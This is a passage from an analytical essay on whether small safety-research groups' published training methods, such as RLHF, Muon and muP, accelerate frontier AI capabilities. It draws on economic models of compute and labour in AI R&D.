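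Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and as far as he could tell, RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. No other lab that focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but many of its people had come from the same group at OpenAI. He also didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have left RLHF alone if somebody had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. And if RLHF was so obvious, why did a year and a half pass between GPT-3 and ChatGPT? (It was closer to two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.)

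A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports both of them. He said in early 2023 that developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, and that he had expected one of them to build something like it. The model caused little excitement in that time, which suggests that the chat interface and free access made the difference, as Christiano believed. But nobody else built the product in those ten months, so it can't have been that inevitable. The developers had a partial excuse, because OpenAI's rules prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots for a long time.

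The argument then turned to older versions of the model. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a model of people's ratings (RLHF). Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the newer version was only modestly better. One commenter who had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was in a different class. Another noted that OpenAI might have trained the two versions on different data, so RLHF might not explain all of the difference.

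Another problem with the comparison is that both versions learned from people's ratings of a model's answers, so both count as RLHF in the broad sense that some people use. The comparison therefore isolates the value of adding reinforcement learning to ratings. It can't measure how much weaker both versions would have been if nobody had thought of using ratings, and the safety researchers who developed RLHF had also worked on using ratings.

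Then in February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine, Bing, a chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that a company needs RLHF to make a chatbot it can sell. Others thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job. The chatbot repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those was trained with reinforcement learning. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft only trained on more examples, its chatbot would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT. I think another commenter made the most useful observation, that scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave. RLHF may have improved those scores modestly and that behavior a lot, and a large company cares about both.

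Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano at first found this unreasonable because, he said, if every important event of those years had an effect that large, the total would far exceed the total variation in AI investment. He later withdrew part of this objection because the variances of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100².

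Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this could easily vary by half from year to year and that successful products explained about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to be worth $10 billion. He found this plausible for the biggest AI product in years, and he raised his estimate of its impact by half after an analyst reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

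Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted the $10 billion figure, because it was only 2–5 percent more investment. He guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks. The conversion formula gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2–5 percent puts it 10 to 26 days ahead of schedule, but investment is only one factor in when powerful AI arrives.

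Habryka's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the money ChatGPT attracted by three to five because he thought it would go to research on powerful AI more directly than most AI investment does. He said this multiplier was a guess. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

The total may also be too high. Another commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each could hire and equip about 55,000 people, at companies that had 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of the total instead of a few percent, so either ChatGPT mattered far more than Christiano allowed or, more likely, the $10 billion estimate was too high.

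These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Habryka assigned at least half of it to RLHF, which comes to four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF accounted for a quarter of his one to four weeks, it sped things up by two to seven days. He also believed that people would eventually have found out how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which happened in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

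## Is AI progress limited by ideas or by resources?

The second premise of the small-share argument is that a group's share of the progress roughly matches its share of the effort. On the rough numbers above, safety researchers who study training might have 9 percent of the people but only 0.1 percent of the compute. The premise therefore can't be tested without some account of how people and compute combine to produce progress.

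### Labour, compute and how easily one replaces the other

Economists model research as a kind of production, in which people and machines go in and better methods come out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied a standard version to AI labs. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute a lab spends on research, and L is its labour, which can include AI systems as well as people. θ only sets the scale, and λ stands for the diminishing returns to parallel research. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. F combines compute and labour into one quantity of research effort:

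F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

A lab with a high σ can make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or by settling questions with small runs instead of large ones. If σ is low, every idea needs a large run before anyone can trust it, and extra researchers are soon left waiting for chips. The table starts from a lab with one unit of compute, one unit of labour and a γ of one half, so its research effort is 1. It then multiplies the labour while holding compute fixed.

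| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + 1/L), which stays below 2 however many researchers join. But the first column hardly changes from row to row until σ gets close to zero. People argue about σ mostly because they want to know whether millions of AI researchers could set off runaway progress, but for a few dozen extra humans, the weight on labour matters more than σ.

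A lab's budget gives a clue to that weight. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. Ten percent more researchers would then add a little over 3 percent to research effort, which is close to Christiano's guess of 3 percent for the effect on progress. His guess was also meant to allow for overlapping work, so on this evidence it is slightly generous. Pay's share of the cost may also have fallen since. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes compute's share of research spending as a measure of how far AI has taken over work that people used to do, and the higher that share is, the less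 an additional human researcher adds.

The same formula shows what a small group could produce by itself. Suppose the labs have one unit of each input, and the safety groups have a tenth of the labour and a thousandth of the compute. The safety groups' research effort would be 3 percent of the labs' if σ is 2, 1 percent if σ is 1, and 0.2 percent if σ is 0.5. Even if labour and compute were perfect substitutes, it would be 5 percent. Headcount alone would suggest 10 percent, so it overstates the safety groups' expected output whenever compute matters at all.

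These figures leave out the effect of safety groups publishing their work. An untested idea is like a little extra labour at every lab that reads about it. A tested finding adds to A directly, and labs can skip some of the experiments that led to it. The more compute limits progress, the more it helps to skip those experiments.

In this model, however, an addition to A fades, because the labs have used up one of the easier discoveries and the next ones are harder. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. Those growth rates are consistent only if 1 − φ equals λ, and a small gain in A then shrinks at a rate of λ × ln 3 a year. Half of the gain is gone after about two years if λ is 0.3, and after less than eight months if λ is 1. By then, a finding that had put labs 35 days ahead would be worth about 18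 days.

### Has anyone measured σ?

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs had shifted heavily towards it. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

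Their second calculation assumes that a lab needs experiments close to the size of its best models. Those models have grown so fast that these experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

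The two results put the labs near opposite ends of the table, and further checks don't settle which is right. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when only the years from 2020 on were used, and to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently. An estimate of 0.89 would mean that the inputs limit each other instead of replacing each other. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but that description doesn't fit the 0.89 estimate.

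A more basic problem with the data is that nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they spent on research each year. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio's exact value doesn't matter, because a constant drops out of the calculation. But assuming that the ratio never changed also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate reflects only changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

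The labs' experience with uneven growth in compute and labour is also evidence. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, calculated in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with σ at about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which matches the table's limit of 32. One critic replied that the ratio of compute to labour has already changed by several orders of magnitude, and that with a low σ one of the two would have become a hard limit by now. Davidson found this compelling against the simple model but weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, where growth in the size of AI models has absorbed much of the new compute.

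Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips can do more and more research. This holds if researchers keep testing on models of the same capability, but not if labs use every gain to build more capable ones, because the experiments then grow as fast as the savings.

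The newest estimate doesn't help much with this question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but he takes the figure from an existing model of AI automation. His σ also measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and he leaves out experiment compute.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive, and historical data may never settle the question, because the two grew together. By the estimates they collect, staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They suggest that labs randomly vary teams' labour and compute and compare the results. It would be easier to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.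 Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also call for experiments. Until a lab runs some, firm claims that compute does or doesn't limit AI research rest on intuition.

### What did past discoveries cost?

Many AI innovations have not needed huge experiments, which safety groups could hardly have run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 model that was tiny by 2025 standards. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a type of AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022.

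Training the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight older chips. Training a frontier model in 2025 took at least 10^25, or 250,000 times as many. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, eight of them cost about $140,000 a year, which two safety researchers with $100,000 of compute each could pay for. So a lack of machines would not have stopped a small group from developing many of the innovations that the leading open models use.

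Barnett acknowledges that his figures underestimate the computing resources these methods required. He counted only the experiments that the inventors published, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later, larger tests that convinced other people. He also couldn't include unpublished methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed many chips for a realistic test. One method for spreading a model over many chips used hardware roughly equivalent to 50 H100s.

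The cost is also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. At the same $2 an hour per chip, running that many chips for four months would use up the $6 million that the 60 safety researchers in the earlier example had for a year.

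The value of an innovation may depend on how much compute its user has. An earlier estimate held that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of network before transformers, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

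On a logarithmic scale, the combined improvements kept only about two thirds of the value they had separately. If a published finding that cuts compute by 10 percent in isolation lost value in the same proportion inside a lab's model, it would be worth about 24 days instead of 35.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy level of accuracy to 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated it to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. They estimate that two changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain up to 2023, again on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between larger models and more data. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, both large organizations, made those two discoveries.

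The result rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest network tested had 29 million weights, and it leaves out improvements in data and everything after 2023. If it is roughly right, it supports both sides of the argument. Gains come mostly from a few ideas, so a group's share of the effort poorly predicts its contribution, and the eight-chip transformer shows that such an idea can be found with little compute. But the ideas that matter most can look modest in small tests, and a group without much compute can neither recognise them with confidence nor get their full benefit, so the lab with the most compute gains the most from them, whoever finds them.

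### Ideas, or knowing which ideas work

"Ideas are the bottleneck" can mean that people can't think of enough things to try, or that they can't tell which of their ideas will work. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant argued for the second meaning, saying that there are far too many ideas about how to improve AI and that most papers don't move the field. This participant said researchers have learned to ignore a proposal unless it comes with strong experimental evidence or the endorsement of somebody they respect. Another participant added that deep learning's history is full of insights that were right for the wrong reasons and brilliant ones that turned out to be useless, and thought that people who learn only about the successes overrate insight.

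Studies that tested many ideas support this view. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tried many of the published modifications of the transformer in the same setup, and most gave no meaningful improvement. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that, among changes the field had adopted, a handful produced most of the gains. Careful tuning can also change how well an idea appears to work. Researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse for transformers than Adam, a more elaborate training method. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap once the settings were well tuned, though in their own tests they struggled to get plain gradient descent to work beyond small batches of data.

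Christiano went further in the 2023 argument about capabilities externalities (the comment is apparently his). He wrote that the field consistently overrates clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He thought safety researchers have plenty of ideas more interesting than adding layers, but so do capabilities researchers, and most of these ideas are irrelevant to progress. His opponent believed that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers, because they try harder to imagine what advanced AI would look like, and cited Christiano's own work on human feedback (RLHF). Christiano thought RLHF was an example of the opposite, because it involves avoiding cleverness, adding layers and optimising for what you want.

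If he is right, a typical published idea about training, such as a new layer, speeds up the labs very little. It adds one more item to a long list of things to test. But a paper that explains why a certain kind of change stops working in larger models could let a lab cross fifty items off the list.

*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft by an economist at METR, compares research to a search for high points in a landscape. If the height of each point is random, knowing one point's height doesn't help predict the heights of its neighbours, so every point has to be tested and even a very intelligent searcher has no advantage. If the landscape has a hidden structure, someone who works it out can skip most of the tests. The draft treats AI as the searcher, but the same reasoning applies to human theorists. Training science is an attempt to find that structure, so its practitioners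 can't consistently say both that they are learning how training works and that what they learn couldn't save a lab any experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's second model gives this a number. They define the supply of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute) / (training compute of the frontier model)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier's size give reliable answers, x is 1,000. They treat x as fixed. Suppose instead that a safety group publishes a finding that lets everybody get the same answers from runs half as large. Then x doubles, and every lab has twice as many useful experiments without buying a chip. In that case a severe shortage of compute makes the group's finding more valuable, which is the reverse of what it does to an ordinary idea.

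I know of no safety finding that has had such a dramatic effect, and others would probably make such findings soon anyway, since many people at the labs already work on extrapolation. But a defender of the small-share argument can't dismiss safety findings by saying that compute is the bottleneck.

### What AI agents make scarce

AI agents, which write code, run it and act on the results over many steps, could supply so much research labour that labour stops being scarce. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on how many of its tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how much the tasks it can't do slow down the rest.

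Cunningham and colleagues collect many of the labs' own 2026 figures on their use of AI. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, and the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures all come from companies that sell the products. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

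AI could supply a very large amount of research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute could generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a margin of a factor of ten either way. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute than today's systems, and that OpenAI stopped serving customers.

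Suppose that agents multiply a lab's research labour by 100 while its experiment compute stays the same. The formula then gives very different values to different contributions from outside:

| Contribution | Added research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more labour | 9% | 0.1% |
| Twice as many useful experiments | 8% | 98% |

If σ is low, one more researcher with ideas to test adds almost nothing, and the small-share argument becomes very strong for ordinary findings. Almost all the remaining value comes from making experiments need less compute or yield more information. If σ is high, additional labour still counts, but a few dozen human researchers add a trivial amount to millions of AI researchers unless they can do something the AIs can't.

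*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple it can reach and then stops. Adding a second robot of the same height doesn't help. A forum version, *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D*, estimates from a very loose reading of the evidence that agents in March 2026 could improve an algorithm by as much as a professional would in a month, but would then need a stronger model or better tools to go further.

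Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect less help with designing new architectures, where a real check requires an expensive training run. This limits the total gain. If training needs two processes that cost the same, and agents reduce the cost of one to nothing, training becomes only twice as efficient. Any further gain has to come from the other process.

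AI agents probably weaken the case against publishing tricks that an agent could find in an afternoon of small tests, because the labs would soon have those anyway. They probably strengthen the case against publishing insights into what happens only at large scale, which are harder for agents to reach because they have to wait for the same chips as everyone else. Agents also make it easier for a lab to try out every new paper, which shortens the time between publication and use.

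How fast agents take over research is also important, because early findings matter more than late ones in a field that speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities scale increased research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold productivity gain over that span is right, it comes to about 9 percent per point, below that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe this figure is rising, and they call their calculation rough.

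Tadepalli's model is closer to the threshold. Progress accelerates without more chips or people in 49 percent of his simulations, a figure he doesn't regard as a probability. In 80 percent of them, progress is limited more by how quickly models become cheaper to run than by how many research tasks they can do. If he is right, a published method that makes models cheaper to run would help the labs more than one that teaches models a new skill, but he assumes that labs can always run enough experiments.

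The remaining human advantage may be judgement about what to try next, and that could be temporary too. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than the company's researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This result deserves little weight until an outside group repeats the comparison. If the trend is real, labs will have plenty of ideas and judgement but will run short of compute for experiments, which safety groups have the least of.

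## Can one published finding from a small group spread through the industry?

Ten labs can use the same training method and each get its full benefit, whereas compute used for one experiment is unavailable for another. Economists call goods that can be shared this way non-rival, and this property is the core of the reply to the small-share argument. A safety group has very little compute of its own, but a method it finds using eight chips could change what a frontier lab gets out of a hundred thousand.

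OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of released models. Suppose a small group spends $1 million, including failed attempts, to find a method that cuts the compute for such runs by 10 percent, and five labs with budgets like OpenAI's adopt it. Together the labs save $250 million a year, which is 250 times what the group spent. The labs spend $25 billion a year on R&D compute, so the group's spending equals 0.004 percent of theirs and the method saves them 1 percent. If the method also made the labs' experiments cheaper, the saving could be up to ten times larger. Even a gain of a percent or two could save tens of millions of dollars, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026).

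The example assumes that five labs adopt the method. Each would have to hear of it, believe it, get it to work on models thousands of times larger than the inventors', and not already have something as good. Two now well-known methods, Muon and maximal update parametrisation, met these conditions to different degrees.

### What Muon changes

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a network's weights after each batch of training examples. An optimiser starts from the gradient, which gives how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. For about ten years the standard optimisers were Adam and its close variant AdamW. Adam sets the size of each weight's change using only that weight's recent gradients.

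Most weights, though, sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Any change to a matrix is a sum of simpler changes, called directions here, each with its own strength. In transformers, a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest and dominate every step. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so the weak ones count too. With G for the gradient, W for the weights and η for the step size (the learning rate), the method is:

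M_t = μ × M_{t−1} + G_t

M_t = U Σ Vᵀ

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × U Vᵀ

M is a running total of recent gradients, and μ sets how slowly old ones fade. U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths, so the last line takes a step using only the directions.

Splitting M exactly is slow on AI chips. Muon instead scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, and then applies the same polynomial five times, which takes only multiplication and addition. Each pass leaves the directions alone and turns a strength s into

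3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Two directions with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 both come out at about 0.7. Ideally they would come out at 1, but errors of this size don't seem to harm training.

Researchers still disagree about why Muon works. Keller Jordan, its main developer, speculated that the weak directions matter for learning and that ordinary updates neglect them. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that random or inverted strengths work just as well. Safety researchers who study training mostly want explanations, but labs adopted Muon without an agreed one.

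### From a speed contest to trillion-weight models

Jordan developed Muon in 2024 with a handful of collaborators. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had earlier recommended the polynomial approach in a theory paper, and Yuchen Jin supplied most of the chip time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had released nanoGPT, a short program that trains a small language model, and people were competing to train the model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time. In October 2024, Muon made the record run 1.35 times as fast. Seven people set the next twelve records, all using Muon.

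The project's largest test trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to the level of GPT-2 XL, the biggest version of GPT-2. This took ten hours on eight H100 chips, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) put the cost at $175 in *Muon*. Failed attempts add to that, but the whole project probably cost far less than the $1 million in the example above.

Jordan's write-up in late 2024 left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights, whether engineers could spread its calculations over a large cluster, and whether Muon would help after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

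Within months, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was testing Muon at larger scale. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage shrank in larger models with longer training, because some weights kept growing. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. They also found that the size of Muon's steps depended on the shape of the matrix, and corrected for it. They then matched the steps to AdamW's typical size, so that a lab could reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. With these changes they trained a model with 16 billion weights and released their code.

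Problems appeared again at the next size up, in a test on a model with 53 billion weights. The attention scores, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word, quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high often cause jumps in the error and sometimes ruin a run. The Moonshot team added a rule that shrinks the weights behind any score above a limit. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that, with this rule, a model of about a trillion weights trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single jump in the error.

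Other Chinese labs followed. The blogger varunneal lists Z.ai's GLM 4.5 among the models that use Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Muon with faster and more stable training of a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The labs also share refinements. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention scores, and notes that work on GLM 5 and Kimi K3 confirmed the benefit.

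### How much compute does Muon save?

Training a trillion-weight model twice to compare optimisers would be very expensive, so the measurements come from smaller models. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights and found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same result. They tuned AdamW carefully and then used the same settings for Muon, so the comparison doesn't seem to favour Muon. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that Muon and similar methods progressed 30 to 40 percent faster per step than well-tuned AdamW on models of up to 1.2 billion weights.

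The 52 percent may not hold at larger sizes. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each optimiser's results, with error falling as compute to the power of −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW. If these curves held, the gap between the optimisers would slowly narrow. Starting from a run where Muon needs 52 percent of AdamW's compute, it would need about 74 percent in a run 10,000 times larger, though rounding in the published exponents alone would allow roughly 60 to 90 percent. Five small models can't support an extrapolation that long, but the curves give no reason to expect a larger saving at the frontier.

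*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested Muon under conditions closer to those at the frontier. Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion weights. It also kept working when each step used up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger steps let a lab spread one run over more chips, a benefit that small tests can't show.

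*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) reports the result least favourable to Muon. On two language models with 18 and 34 million weights, Muon had 3–4 percent lower average error than AdamW for the same amount of data. But for the same training time, AdamW was ahead by 3–7 percent, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the run.

This is mostly a matter of scale. Muon's extra computation, as a share of the rest, is at most

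(passes × width of the model) / (tokens per step)

For the larger of the two language models, that is 5 × 384 / 4,096, or 47 percent. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and 16 million tokens per step, it would be 0.5 percent. *Dion* (2025) objects that this figure assumes chips never repeat each other's work, and that existing versions of Muon couldn't avoid such repetition. Even so, NVIDIA measured only about 2 percent lower throughput for Kimi K2 with Muon than with AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timings to large models.

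The formula for days gained turns the main measurements into time:

| Measured gain | Days if algorithmic progress is 3x a year | Days if it is 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52 percent of AdamW's compute (Liu and colleagues) | 217 | 133 |
| 1.35 times as fast (the speed contest) | 100 | 61 |
| No gain in equal time (Akhtar and colleagues, language models) | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the first two rows are far larger than the few days Christiano guessed for his own early work. If they applied to the most capable models, a few people with eight chips would have sped up the field more than many large teams did. But the figures are upper limits, for several reasons.

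The gain may partly overlap with other improvements. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) combined Muon with several architecture changes in small models and found that the main gains mostly add up, with small interactions. This mildly supports using the full figure.

More importantly, Muon had competitors, including SOAP, another optimiser that treats weights as matrices. SOAP grew out of Shampoo, a method Google researchers published in 2018. Khona and colleagues found that an improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon, and *Fantastic Optimizers* found that SOAP overtook Muon when there was a lot of data per weight. SOAP uses much more memory and had to be modified before it was stable with large steps, so without Muon the labs might have taken another year or so to reach a similar saving. If so, Muon's lasting effect is much smaller than 100 days.

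Frontier labs may also have already had an optimizer as good as Muon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell when, or whether, these labs switched from AdamW. Almost all public evidence of adoption comes from companies that release their models' weights, and these companies were behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was about three to six months behind. Muon clearly helped such companies catch up, but its effect on the most capable models is unknown.

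### Maximal update parametrisation

Unlike Muon, which has no agreed theory behind it, maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a recipe derived from theory. It deals with the learning rate and similar settings that engineers choose before training. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and searching for the right one at full size means paying for several full-size runs.

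Greg Yang and Edward Hu, then at Microsoft, studied what happens to a network as its layers become very wide (with many units in each). In a simplified version of their reasoning, a unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from n units in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. One training step with Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate η, and the changes tend to reinforce each other, so the unit's total shifts by about n × η. Doubling the width therefore doubles the shift.

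muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by n to keep the shift constant. If the best rate at a width of 256 is r, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be r/16. Separate rules cover the first and last layers and the size of the starting weights. muP aims to let every layer change as much as it can without becoming unstable as the network gets wider, hence "maximal update".

Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested the rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the training run. Ten full-size trials would have used ten times as much compute as the training run, but few labs would run that many, since they can extrapolate from medium-sized runs by rules of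 thumb. The realistic saving depends on how much better muP's settings are than an experienced engineer's guess, which is harder to measure.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, muP raises x, which measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. muP is therefore an example of theory making scarce compute go further, but only for a few settings. A lab can use a small run with muP to find a good learning rate for a large model, but not to find out whether a new architecture will still work at that size.

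muP spread more slowly than Muon. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that it works in most settings on models of up to 10 billion weights, yet described it as not widely adopted two years after publication, perhaps because it is complicated to implement and its theory is hard to follow. The chip company Cerebras used it in a family of open models in 2023. Meta announced a method called MetaP for its Llama 4 models in 2025, which sounds similar, but it published no details. The two cases also meet: Jordan and colleagues advise users to scale Muon's learning rate as muP prescribes, so that they don't have to tune it again for larger models.

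Several of muP's developers worked at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became its chief scientist. OpenAI could therefore use the method before it was published, so publication made no difference for that lab, at least.

Two other methods that spread widely came from university researchers. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes exactly the same attention scores as standard attention but runs faster because it moves less data around the chip. Direct preference optimisation, which a Stanford group published in 2023, trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the reinforcement learning step in RLHF.

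None of these four methods came out of safety research. Jordan and his collaborators were trying to win a speed contest, and muP came from theorists and engineers who wanted to train large models well. Direct preference optimisation is the closest to safety, because it simplifies RLHF, which safety researchers had developed. The cases show that a small group can have a large effect when it is trying to make training cheaper. They are much weaker evidence about groups with other aims, which are the subject of the small-share argument's third premise.

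### Why these methods spread

Testing Muon took very little compute. One of its benchmarks, a small image classifier, trained in 2.6 seconds on a single chip. Anyone who doubted the result could put AdamW back into the contest code and try to beat the record. AdamW takes less time per step, so a better-tuned AdamW would have won if Muon's advantage weren't real. Jordan, whom varunneal quotes as saying "I only trust speedruns," thinks this is much stronger evidence than a paper with good-looking results.

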